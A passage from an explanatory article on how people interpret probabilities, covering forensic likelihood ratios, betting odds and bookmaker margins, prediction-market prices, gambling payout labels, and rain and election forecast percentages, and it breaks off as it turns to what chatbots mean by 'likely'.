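| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong |
| 1 million or more | extremely strong |

This scale resembles the official scales for "likely" and "rare", but its words stand for likelihood ratios instead of probabilities. In the DNA example, an expert would correctly report "extremely strong support" for the view that the suspect is the source, even though the suspect is probably not the source. A juror who takes the phrase to mean "extremely likely" commits the prosecutor's fallacy, even if the expert never gave a number.

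Other scales use different words and ranges. Morrison and colleagues object to "support" altogether, because the word leaves out what a likelihood ratio compares. The alternative is to say that the findings are "much more probable" if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. None of the 17 papers tested whether people understand this wording better.

When evidence is weak, describing its strength in words can lead people to count it for the wrong side. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) describes two experiments with students and people recruited online. Mock jurors who read a likelihood ratio of 4.5 became more inclined to think the defendant guilty, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by NASW, the American association of science writers. Those who read that the evidence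 gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution became less inclined to think so, although the evidence was equally strong. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect.

A follow-up experiment by Martire and colleagues compared four formats.

| Format | Participants who showed the effect |
|---|---|
| words alone | 64% |
| a mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| words with the full scale and its numbers | 32% |
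| likelihood ratio as a number | 13% |

Jurors may expect the prosecution to bring its best evidence, and treat "weak" as a sign that it has none. Or they may take "weak support" to mean that the hypothesis itself is improbable. If they were simply misreading "weak" in this way, weak support for the *defence* should have made people in the experiments more inclined to convict. It did not, which is slight evidence that jurors instead hold the prosecution's experts to a higher standard.

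Whatever its cause, this error is worse than the ordinary vagueness that leads a reader to take "likely" as 60% instead of 75%, because it moves the reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Printing the scale halved the problem, and giving the number alone reduced it further. Words might still be worth using if they protected jurors from the prosecutor's fallacy, as Thompson and Newman's 26% suggests. But that protection is doubtful, because in a later study 84% of people who had read the evidence in words accepted a fallacious statement.

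### Explaining the ratio to jurors

An obvious remedy is for the expert to explain what the number means. Most earlier experiments included no such explanation and used written testimony, although jurors in many countries mostly listen to witnesses. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert witness who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation of what it meant.

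| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| used the ratio correctly | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| gave the answer the prosecutor's fallacy would produce | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Morrison and colleagues left out of these counts people whose answers fitted a category but who had started from even odds, because the fallacy and the correct calculation then give the same result. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation helped. Participants with a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight, so some of those who "failed" may have understood the ratio but not fully believed it. The test was also strict, because it required jurors to multiply odds correctly, and a juror could grasp the general idea without managing that. Still, a short explanation evidently helps jurors less than Gigerenzer's session helped gynaecologists,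 who practised the conversion themselves.

### Should the expert give a ratio or a probability?

Most forensic statisticians oppose having the expert do the multiplication and tell the court how probable it is that the suspect is the source, even if hardly anyone else can use a likelihood ratio. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the forensic regulator for England and Wales also oppose this and support reporting the ratio. Their main reason is that the calculation needs prior odds, which depend on the alibi, the witnesses and all the other evidence in the case. The scientist may not know that evidence, and weighing it is the court's job.

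An expert who gives a probability that the suspect is the source has to assume some prior odds. Even odds, which may seem neutral, turn a likelihood ratio of one million into a probability of 99.9999%, the same figure that the prosecutor's fallacy produces. They also imply a 50% chance, before any testing, that the suspect was the source, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

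The practical argument against giving jurors a likelihood ratio is that they have to decide what probably happened, and a ratio leaves them with a calculation that almost none of them can do. Judges have trouble too. Morrison and colleagues call *R v T*, a 2010 ruling by the Court of Appeal in England, an infamous example of a court misunderstanding likelihood ratios. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) presents the ratio as a way for examiners and lawyers to avoid the fallacy. A ratio can keep the expert from stating the fallacy, but the experiments give little reason to think it keeps jurors from committing it.

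Earlier reviews could not establish whether people find likelihood ratios harder to understand than other formats. Morrison and colleagues do not try to settle this, because they assume that the alternatives are logically untenable and ask only how best to present the ratio. That assumption is sound for probabilities with hidden prior odds, but it is less clearly a reason to rule out a probability when the expert states the prior odds.

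Other critics doubt the ratio itself. Two experts at NIST, the American standards institute, have warned that using it can let an expert's personal preferences influence the testimony. Different experts can choose different data and statistical models, and some have no data and rely on judgment. In one study, handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were, and their estimates were off by 20 percentage points on average. This is a good reason to ask how an expert arrived at a ratio. Giving a probability instead would not avoid the problem, since the expert would have to calculate it from the same ratio.

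Medicine has largely avoided this dispute because a doctor usually has some idea of how common a disease is among similar patients, and nobody objects to the doctor using it. The doctor can tell a patient with a positive mammogram that about 9 in 98 women with this result have cancer. In court, an expert could come close to this by giving the ratio with a table like the one above, so that jurors can look up the probability that follows from their own view of the other evidence. Nance and Morris tested such a chart with former jurors and people called for jury service, using a ratio of 25. With the chart, 9% gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 8% without it, and on average people still gave the evidence less weight than the ratio warranted.

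## Betting odds in three formats

A betting price is easier to turn into a probability than a likelihood ratio is, because the conversion doesn't require prior odds. The reader still has to know which of three formats the price is in. The resulting probability is usually a little too high because bookmakers build their profit into the price.

Suppose a bookmaker will pay a profit of $150 on a winning stake of $100. The price can take these forms:

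| Format | Price | Meaning | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| decimal | 2.50 | a winning stake of 1 returns 2.50, stake included | 1 / price = 1 / 2.50 = 40% |
| fractional | 3/2 | a winning stake of 2 earns a profit of 3 | second number / sum of both = 2 / 5 = 40% |
| American | +150 | a winning stake of 100 earns a profit of 150 | 100 / (price + 100) = 100 / 250 = 40% |

Someone who places this bet 100 times stakes $10,000 in all. Each winning bet returns $250, so the bettor breaks even with 40 wins.

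American odds for favourites have a minus sign, and the number is the stake that earns a profit of 100. At −150, a stake of 150 wins 100, so the implied probability is 150 / (150 + 100), or 60%.

These formulas convert one format into another:

decimal price = fractional price + 1

American price = +100 × (decimal price − 1), if the decimal price is 2 or more

American price = −100 / (decimal price − 1), if the decimal price is under 2

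For 3/2, the first formula gives 2.50 and the second gives +150.

According to Sports Illustrated's *Gambling 101*, Americans mostly use the American format, the British use fractions (as does horse racing generally), and the rest of Europe uses decimals, as does Canada. Australians also use decimals. Some betting sites let customers choose, so a bettor's country is only a rough guide to the format they know.

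British racing tried to move away from fractions in 2010. Shuback (2010), in *British books adapting to new math*, illustrated the difficulty with them by asking how much a winning £50 bet at 8-13 would pay back. The profit is 50 × 8/13, or £30.77, so the bettor would collect £80.77, a sum few people could work out at the racecourse.

The proposed replacement mixed decimals with fractional odds, which could have caused new confusion. City AM's *Odds shake-up will work in the bookies' favour, says McCririck* reported that 6/4, the traditional way to write 3/2, would become "1.5/1". The same price is 2.50 in ordinary decimal odds, which include the stake. Standardbred Canada's *Britain To Trial Decimal Odds* reported that 15/8 would become 1.9/1. Because 15/8 is exactly 1.875, this rounding lowers the implied probability from 34.8% to 34.5%.

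The racing pundit John McCririck also objected that decimals let bookmakers give customers less. Under the old system the next price after 7/2 was 4/1, but with decimals a bookmaker could move from 3.5/1 to only 3.6/1. The bookmakers who tried the new prices at Ascot considered the trial a failure, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bookies fail to see decimal point*.

### How readers can misread each format

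| Price | Misreading | Correct implied probability | Received probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | odds in favour | 40% | 60% |
| 4/9 | an ordinary fraction | 69% | 44% |
| +150 | −150, because someone dropped the sign | 40% | 60% |
| 1.50 | 1.5 to 1 against | 67% | 40% |
| 1.50 | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 67% | 60% |
| 2.50 | 2.5 to 1 against | 40% | 29% |

The odds of 4/9 come from the statistics magazine Significance, which describes a £30,000 bet by Tony Barlow on the Conservatives to win the 1979 British election. They may be easier to misread than 3/2, because a reader could mistake 4/9 for a probability, while 3/2 is more than 1 and so can't be one.

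Reversing the odds, or dropping the sign from an American price, gives the probability that the event will *not* happen. The error is small near 50%, but it turns a 10% chance (+900) into a 90% chance (−900). Mistaking a decimal price for a ratio against matters most for favourites and hardly at all for longshots, which are unlikely to win. For example, a decimal price of 20.00 implies 5%, and 20 to 1 against implies 4.8%.

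American odds can also confuse people about which of two outcomes is more likely. An outcome at +200 is less likely than one at +150, but an outcome at −200 is more likely than one at −150.

Even guides for beginners contain mistakes. One from Sports Illustrated says that a side with decimal odds of 2.01 or higher is the favourite and one at 1.99 or lower is the underdog, which is backwards. In the guide's example, the New Orleans Saints are the favourites at 1.52 and their opponents are at 2.60. The guide also says that a $100 bet at 1.52 "returns $52", but that is only the profit, and a winning bettor would collect $152.

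### The bookmaker's margin

American bookmakers often offer odds of −110 on each side of an evenly matched bet, or about 1.91 in decimal odds. The implied probability of each side is 110/210, or 52.4%. The true probabilities must add up to 100% because one side must win, but the implied probabilities add up to 104.8% because the odds include the bookmaker's margin.

The usual way to remove the margin is to divide each implied probability by the total:

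estimated probability = implied probability / sum of the implied probabilities of all outcomes

Here, 52.4 / 104.8 gives 50% for each side. If the two sides had decimal prices of 2.50 and 1.50, the implied probabilities would be 40% and 66.7%, which total 106.7%. Dividing each by the total gives 37.5% and 62.5%. A reader who has only the price of 2.50 can't do this calculation, and knows only that the bet breaks even if that side wins 40% of the time.

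When both sides are priced at −110, their implied probabilities add up to 1.048. Dividing 1 by that total gives 0.955, so bettors who know no more than the bookmaker should get back about 95.5 cents of every dollar they stake, an average loss of about 4.5 cents.

Both calculations assume that the bookmaker takes the same percentage from every outcome. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) tested this assumption on 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches and found that it was false in both sports. Hegarty and Whelan divided the bets into ten groups by estimated chance of winning. In football, the bets least likely to win lost 17% of the money staked on average, while those most likely to win lost 2%. In tennis, the losses were 23% and 3%. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias.

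A bettor who uses the standard formula will therefore underestimate the loss on a typical bet. In football, the formula predicted an average loss of 6.5% across all available bets, but the actual loss was 7.8%. Its estimated probabilities are also too high for longshots and too low for favourites.

Other methods take more of the margin from the longshots. One, the power method, raises every implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose a football match has decimal prices of 1.20 for a home win, 7.00 for a draw and 15.00 for an away win. The implied probabilities add up to 104.3%, and the power is about 1.075.

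| Outcome | Implied probability | Divided by the total | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|
| home win | 83.3% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| draw | 14.3% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| away win | 6.7% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The two methods differ by only a point or so on the away win, but that is almost a fifth of its probability.

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared several such methods on 90,014 football matches. The power method's assumption did not fit the data either. Shin's method assumes that bookmakers raise their margins to protect themselves against bettors with inside information. If so, markets with larger margins should have more accurate prices, but the paper found no significant link. The paper's own method assumes that bookmakers want to be equally confident of making a profit on each outcome, and it beat the others for most of the five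 bookmakers studied.

There is no single correct way to convert a betting price to a probability, so a statement such as "the odds give them a 37.5% chance" depends on the method as well as the price. The choice of method will not matter much for most casual readers, unless they are asking about a longshot.

### Prediction-market prices in cents

A prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket lets people trade contracts on whether something will happen. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Buying at 40 cents is the same bet as accepting decimal odds of 2.50, and before fees both break even at a 40% probability. The price in cents is easier to read because the number is the implied percentage, and readers can't reverse the odds or miss a plus or minus sign.

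People commonly treat the price as the crowd's probability, as *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes, but the two differ for several reasons, the simplest of which is the fee. On Kalshi, a buyer who accepts an existing offer pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), according to River Markets, a prediction-market company. At 40 cents the fee is 1.7 cents, so the buyer breaks even if the true probability is 41.7%. The fee on a longshot is smaller in cents but larger as a share of the price. Contracts at 5 cents and 95 cents both have a fee of about a third of a cent, which adds 6.7% to the cost of the first but only 0.35% to the cost of the second.

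Buyers and sellers also want different prices. If the cheapest contract that pays $1 on "yes" costs 41 cents and the cheapest that pays $1 on "no" costs 61 cents, the two add up to 102 cents. A reader who sees only the first price might think the market's exact probability of "yes" is 41%, but the price of "no" implies 39%.

Prediction markets also have a favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers* (2026) and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached closing. But cheap contracts won far less often than needed to break even, while expensive ones earned small profits. A 5-cent price therefore probably overstates the event's chance. A simple correction may not work for every market, because *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that the pattern of errors in sports markets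 changes as the event approaches, but not steadily in one direction.

A price also doesn't have to equal traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed that many different sets of beliefs can produce the same price, a result that *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) summarises. For example, 100 traders with $1 each might spend it all on whichever side looks cheap to them. If 40 buy "yes" at 40 cents and the other 60 buy "no" at 60 cents, each group gets 100 contracts, so supply matches demand and the price is stable.

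That price shows only that 40 traders think the event has more than a 40% chance and 60 think it has less. If the first group believes 45% and the second 5%, the average belief is 21%. If the groups believe 95% and 35%, the average is 59%. Real traders rarely spend everything on one bet, so the gap between the price and the average belief is probably smaller, but "the market price is 40 cents" is still safer than "traders think there is a 40% chance".

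### Do bettors understand the odds?

There is surprisingly little direct evidence on this. The best comes from *Do Bettors Correctly Perceive Odds?* (Andersson and Nilsson, 2015), in which 186 experienced bettors converted odds into frequencies in three web surveys. They generally did this well, but they couldn't deliberately adjust their answers for different margins, and they tended to overestimate how much the number of profitable bets would vary from month to month.

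Andersson and Nilsson's results fit earlier research in which people judged probabilities accurately when they got constant, clear feedback. Bettors get this feedback because they see the odds and soon learn whether the bet won. Someone who first sees odds of 3/2 in a chatbot's answer hasn't had that practice, so the study gives little reason to expect them to read the odds correctly.

*What's the Line?* (2022), a Temple University dissertation, recruited 703 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, where the three formats are native. It tested whether people would bet more money if they saw American odds before fractional ones. Willingness to bet is a poor measure of understanding, because someone may bet more after misreading the odds or after reading them correctly and liking them. The same sample would have been good for testing whether people misread each other's odds.

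*Disclosure of odds information* (Sprott, Hardesty and Miyazaki, 1998) examines how consumers read the odds that companies disclose. "1:10" and "One in 10" both worked better than "0.1", whether the numbers were simple or complicated. In a second experiment, a sentence explaining the odds improved understanding, but only when its number was simple.

This result is not a good reason for an assistant to write "1:10". The study used it to mean one chance in ten, but British bookmakers use 1/10 as the odds for an overwhelming favourite, with an implied probability of 90.9%. "One in 10" also did well in the experiment and avoids this confusion, though it is subject to the "1 in X" effect seen in patients.

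The "0.1" in the study was a probability. It couldn't have been a decimal betting price, which includes the returned stake and so is never below 1. The result for "0.1" therefore isn't evidence against decimal prices either.

### "Return to player" and "house edge"

Researchers have studied the labels on slot machines and online casino games much more thoroughly. These labels give an average amount of money, which players often mistake for a probability. A game with a "return to player" of 90% pays out £90 in prizes for every £100 that people bet on it. Its "house edge" is the other 10%. (By the same measure, the bet at −110 has a return to player of 95.5%.)

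Neither figure gives the chance of winning. A game could return 90% by paying 90p on every £1 bet, so that the player always loses 10p, or by paying £900 on one £1 bet in a thousand, so that the player has a 0.1% chance of a large prize.

Britain's gambling regulator allows casino games to display either the "house edge" or the "return to player", but they seem to use only the latter. In *Equivalent gambling warning labels are perceived differently*, Newall, Walasek and Ludvig tested both labels on British online gamblers. In the first experiment, 399 people rated their chances of coming out ahead, and those who saw the house edge gave lower ratings. All of them then answered a multiple-choice question about what a 90% payout meant, and just under half were correct. The two most common wrong answers, each chosen by 23.8%, were that 90% of players would win something and that the game would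 give out a prize 9 times in 10.

These people read the number correctly but mistook what it was a percentage of. Those who gave the first wrong answer took it as a share of players, and those who gave the second took it as a share of bets, when it is a share of the money bet. In a second experiment, with 407 gamblers, 66.5% understood the house-edge label ("This game keeps 10% of all money bet on average") and 45.6% understood the return-to-player label. The house-edge label mentions money explicitly, which presumably makes it harder to mistake the percentage for a share of people or prizes. Far fewer people expected a prize 9 times in 10 when they saw this label.

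In an Australian court case, a gambler argued that the return-to-player label misled players into thinking they would receive those returns. The judge ruled that the label was confusing but not misleading, and the case raised the possibility of adding a warning that a machine takes millions of games to approach its average return. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig (2022), in *How best to improve upon return-to-player information in gambling?*, tested such a warning on 603 Australians.

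| Label | Answered correctly | Perceived chance of coming out ahead (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| return to player | 52.9% | 3.99 |
| return to player, with the warning | 63.5% | 2.74 |
| house edge | 79.9% | 3.75 |

The warning lowered people's expectations the most, but more people understood the percentage with the house-edge label. A regulator that looked only at expectations would have picked the warning, although more than a third of its readers still misunderstood the percentage.

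The house edge performed much worse in a larger study, *Comprehension of gambling odds* (2022), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation. BIT gave 5,311 adults a description of an online slot game that kept 7% of the money bet. Each person saw one version of the label and then picked a statement about what it meant.

| Label | Knew that about £93 of every £100 bet goes to prizes |
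|---|---|
| "The theoretical average return to player for this game is 93%" | 27% |
| "This game keeps 7% of all money bet on average" | 33% |
| "Players of this game lose £7 for every £100 bet on average", with a note that the average covers millions of spins | 52% |

BIT's participants may have scored lower than Newall and colleagues' participants because they had several screens of other information to read and could answer "not sure". Still, pounds clearly worked better than percentages. Pounds also seem to have discouraged some people from gambling, since 68% of those who saw the last label chose to play, compared with 75% of those who saw the first.

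But BIT found that the clearest label made more people think there was a limit to what they could lose. A player who reads "lose £7 for every £100 bet" may expect to lose at most £7, although £7 is an average and a player can easily lose the whole £100. The amount bet is also larger than many players realise, because it includes winnings that they bet again. Someone who arrives with £20 and keeps playing may bet £100 in total, and would then lose £7 on average, about a third of their £20.

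No more than 14% of people shown any one label answered all three of BIT's questions correctly. The questions also asked whether wins were guaranteed and whether a player's choices affected the next result. Only 2% of problem gamblers answered all three correctly, compared with 13% of other gamblers. In Britain, however, Newall and colleagues had found that people with more gambling problems were slightly more likely to understand the label. The two studies asked different questions, and a gambler may know what share of the money a machine keeps but still believe that how they play affects the next spin.

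## Percentages in rain and election forecasts

Slot-machine players who see "90%" often know the number but not what it is a percentage of, and people who read weather forecasts have the same problem. Someone who hears "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" may think that it will rain:

- on 30% of days like tomorrow
- in 30% of the area
- for 30% of the time
- according to 30% of forecasters

When weather services forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean roughly that the probability of rain at a given place during the forecast period is 30%. Readers who think the figure refers to 30% of the area or 30% of the time believe that rain is certain and are unsure only where or when it will fall. Asking readers only to repeat the number would not reveal this misreading, because all of them would correctly say 30%.

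### Pedestrians in five cities

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 what that forecast meant. People chose the best and worst of three readings (rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, in 30% of the area, or for 30% of the time) and then explained the forecast in their own words.

| City | Rain percentages in the mass media | People asked | Most popular reading |
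|---|---|---|---|
| New York | since 1965 | 103 | days (about two thirds) |
| Amsterdam | since 1975 | 117 | time |
| Berlin | since the late 1980s | 219 | time |
| Milan | only on the internet | 203 | time |
| Athens | none | 108 | time |

In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third of people took a 30% chance of rain to mean a percentage of days, and more people chose this as the worst of the three readings than chose either of the others. One person in Milan called it "most absurd". In the open answers, several people in New York and Berlin said the forecast meant that 3 in 10 meteorologists expect rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

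New York had used rain percentages the longest and did best, but among the other cities, longer use was not associated with better understanding. People who had been exposed to such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the days reading (a correlation of 0.2). People may have learned little from exposure because hardly anyone explained the number to them, and some explanations were wrong. The Dutch weather service's website, for example, gave the area reading, saying that a chance of 10–30% meant rain "almost nowhere" and 70–90% meant rain "in almost all the regions".

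### Rain here or rain somewhere

Even the official definitions can cause confusion. America's National Weather Service defines the percentage as the chance of measurable rain or snow at any given point in the forecast area. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), a study of how people interpret these forecasts, instead describes the percentage as mainly the share of computer simulations in which at least 1 mm falls *anywhere* in the area.

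The chance of rain somewhere in a forecast area can be much higher than the chance at any one house. Suppose there is a 50% chance of showers, and that they would wet 60% of the area if they came. The chance of rain somewhere is 50%, but the chance at any one house is 30%. If showers were certain and would wet 30% of the area, the chance at any one house would again be 30%. In that case, readers who took "30%" to mean the share of the area that would get rain would be right.

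In 1980, Murphy and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, about this distinction. Only 39% chose the chance of rain at a particular point, which the researchers counted as correct, while 56% chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The area and time readings that were popular in Europe were chosen by 3% each. The two most common answers in Eugene were longer and more carefully worded than the others, which may have made them look more correct.

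### Was the survey question unfair?

Later surveys mostly found the same misreadings. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, studied 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. About three in ten thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and two in ten thought it meant how much of the area would get rain. Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), in *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, questioned 274 people in and around Reading, England. Only 27% chose the reading that it rains on that percentage of days like the one forecast.

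But a third of the people in Reading answered "other", and nearly all of them restated the forecast, for example as a 70% chance that it would be dry. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show what they thought the percentage referred to. Among those who picked one of the three interpretations, 47% chose the one about days.

In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 92 Americans rated several readings of a 30% chance of rain, and 34% called the correct one, "It will rain in 30% of the days like tomorrow", absolutely incomprehensible. The researchers then replaced it with rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", where an ensemble is a set of computer simulations. With this wording, 59% of 114 people answered correctly.

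That figure may be too high. In a pilot study, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to a share of forecasters. The main survey did not offer that misreading as an answer, so some people may have chosen the correct answer for the wrong reason. Another question avoided this problem by asking what was certain, and 73% knew that it might not rain at all. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, but the result still suggests that earlier surveys made the public look more confused than it was.

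### Do people need to know what the percentage means?

There is good evidence that people can use a rain forecast sensibly without being able to define it. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who read the percentage as a share of days, 54% for those who read it as a share of time and 51% for those who read it as a share of area, so the misreadings made little difference.

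People in Reading also made sensible choices. In one task, Abraham and colleagues gave them five possible times for an outdoor activity, each with a chance of rain and how heavy it would be. About 81% chose one of the two best options, a 20% chance of moderate rain or a 40% chance of light rain.

Britain's Met Office reviewed many such studies in *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023). One experiment paid students for picking the right outcome from a temperature forecast. Those who saw a single temperature picked the most probable outcome 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw how uncertain it was. In an online game, more than 8,000 people decided when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw the chance of rain generally did better than those who didn't, and a number such as 40% worked better than a symbol or a label such as "high". Mylne concludes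 that worries about public understanding are no reason to withhold probabilities.

These studies strongly support publishing percentages, but they don't show that misreading one is harmless. Someone who prefers a 20% chance of rain to a 60% chance will choose correctly however they interpret the percentages. To find out whether the misreading matters, researchers would need to test decisions where different interpretations lead to different choices.

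Take a 30% chance of rain at any given point, and suppose that people don't know which hours or places might be wet. They would then work out these chances of staying dry:

| What the person needs | Days reading | Time reading | Area reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| one dry hour in one place | at least 70% | 70% | at least 70% |
| a whole dry day in one place | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| a whole dry day everywhere in the area | at most 70% | 0% | 0% |

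The umbrella question was about a single hour, for which the readings nearly agree. But a farmer who needs a whole dry day to harvest could make a serious mistake by choosing the wrong reading. *Not as gloomy as we thought* gives the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean that rain is certain, puts off the harvest and loses part of the crop.

The critic's argument is even weaker outside weather forecasting. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, but the psychiatrist meant that 30–50% of patients would have a problem.

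### A candidate's chance of winning

Election forecasts cause another confusion because they involve two percentages, the candidate's expected share of the vote and the chance of winning. If the errors in a two-candidate forecast follow a bell curve, the two are related as follows:

chance of winning = Φ((expected vote share − 50) / *s*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the forecast's error in percentage points, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A modest lead in expected vote share can make a candidate very likely to win. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has a 98% chance of winning if *s* is 2.5 points, an 87% chance if it is 4.4 and a 69% chance if it is 10.

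Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether readers confuse the two. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared the participant's views and one who did not. Some saw the preferred candidate's expected vote share, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. Everyone then estimated both figures. When the forecast was a 55% vote share, or the equivalent 87% chance, the average answers were:

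| Forecast shown | Estimated vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, yet they put the chance of a win well below 87%. Doubt about the forecast may partly explain their lower estimates, since many forecasters had been too confident that Clinton would win in 2016.

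Across all the races, 8.6% of people who saw only the chance of winning gave practically that number when asked for the vote share. Of all participants, 38% gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning. That is not always a mistake, because a candidate expected to get exactly 50% of the vote does have a 50% chance of winning, and 17% of participants answered 50% to both.

The two forecasts were not quite equivalent, however. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points either way. Taken literally, that margin would make a candidate on 55% almost certain to win. But the margin made no difference to people's answers, so the mismatch probably did not affect the main result.

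### Confidence and voting

Seeing the chance of winning also made people more certain who would win, by about 7% of the scale's length. It hardly affected whether they said they would vote, and around 93% said they would whichever forecast they saw. People give up nothing by saying this in a survey, so Westwood and colleagues devised a game in which voting cost money.

Researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

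People voted less often the further the chance of winning was from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it only ranged from 40% to 60%, which would have made an effect harder to find.

This drop in voting is not evidence that people misread the probability. It remained when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the probability, and it was no smaller among people who were good with numbers. Someone who correctly understands that their side has a 90% chance may reasonably decide to save the dollar. The game leaves out civic duty and other reasons people vote, so the drop may not carry over to a real election.

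### Ranges, dots and simulations

After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, the American election forecaster Nate Silver wrote that people associate numbers with precision, so probabilities might not be an intuitive way to express uncertainty. Washington Monthly quoted him in 2024, when readers were again following every small change in his probabilities.

According to interviews in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists often show a party's support in the polls as a range instead of an exact percentage. Some use simulations to show how likely a coalition is to win a majority, or how likely a small party is to pass the 5% threshold for seats in the German parliament. Others leave out the uncertainty because the bands for several parties overlap and make the chart unreadable. *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (2021) proposed a band that widens between the latest poll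 and election day, to show readers that a forecast is less certain than a poll.

Researchers have tested some displays, but not always for whether readers understand them. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) cites an experiment with an imaginary election in which short texts and quantile dot plots earned the most trust over time. A quantile dot plot draws one dot for each of a set of equally likely results. But a reader who trusts a chart can still mistake a chance of winning for a share of the vote.

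Westwood and colleagues tested printing both the chance of winning and the vote share. The proportion of people who mistook the chance of winning for the vote share fell from 8.6% to 2.1%. But people who saw both figures estimated the chance of winning less accurately than those who saw only that chance, apparently because the vote share pulled their answers towards 50%.

### What is the percentage a share of?

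A forecast may give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, but tomorrow happens only once. *What are we weighting for?* (2020), a paper on how people weigh probabilities, asks, "in 70% of *what* will it rain?" Before computer models, forecasters could answer that it had rained after 70% of past days with similar weather. Now the answer is often that it rains in 70% of a set of simulations, each showing one way the weather might develop.

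Another way to define a forecast percentage needs no reference class. In 1971, Murphy and Winkler defined a 30% chance of rain as one at which the forecaster would be equally happy with $3 for certain or $10 if it rained. This definition makes sense for a single event, and prediction-market contracts work in much the same way. But checking the forecaster still requires counting how often it rained across many forecasts.

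Choosing similar past cases is harder for an election than for a rainy day. *Warm (for Winter)*, a study of how people infer what a speaker is comparing something with, illustrates this with Joe Biden's chance of re-election in 2024. He could be compared with presidents born in Pennsylvania or with heads of state who governed during pandemics, and each group could give a different percentage. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* notes that it has no generally accepted solution.

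A forecaster can still tell readers which class they used. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding to a 30% rain forecast that it rains after 3 in 10 such forecasts, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They expected this to reduce misunderstandings easily, but *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that explanations and changes of format had so far helped only slightly, if at all. One of the more promising changes was to add the chance that it would *not* rain. In a group of 33 people who saw both chances, about 64% interpreted the forecast correctly.

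For elections, Westwood and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people understand "if the election were repeated 1,000 times, candidate A would win 850 times" better than "an 85% chance of winning". The first wording is harder to mistake for a share of the vote because it gives a number of wins. But the repeated elections are imaginary. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who argue that real presidential elections are too rare to show whether such forecasts are any good.

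## What language models mean by "likely"

Nobody has defined "likely" for a chatbot's answers the way a weather service can define a 30% chance of rain. The model learned the word from text in which people used it for many different probabilities.

In February 2026, *Fortune* ran an article under a headline about chatbots: "They mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". The researcher who wrote it, Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gave these figures only as an example. The study behind the article had asked models to put numbers on words. That doesn't show what a model means when it writes "likely" in an answer of its own, because the word could stand for any of three numbers:

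- its stated meaning, which is the number the model gives when someone asks what the word means
- its hit rate, which is how often the model's statements with that word turn out to be right
- its received probability, which is what readers take the word to convey

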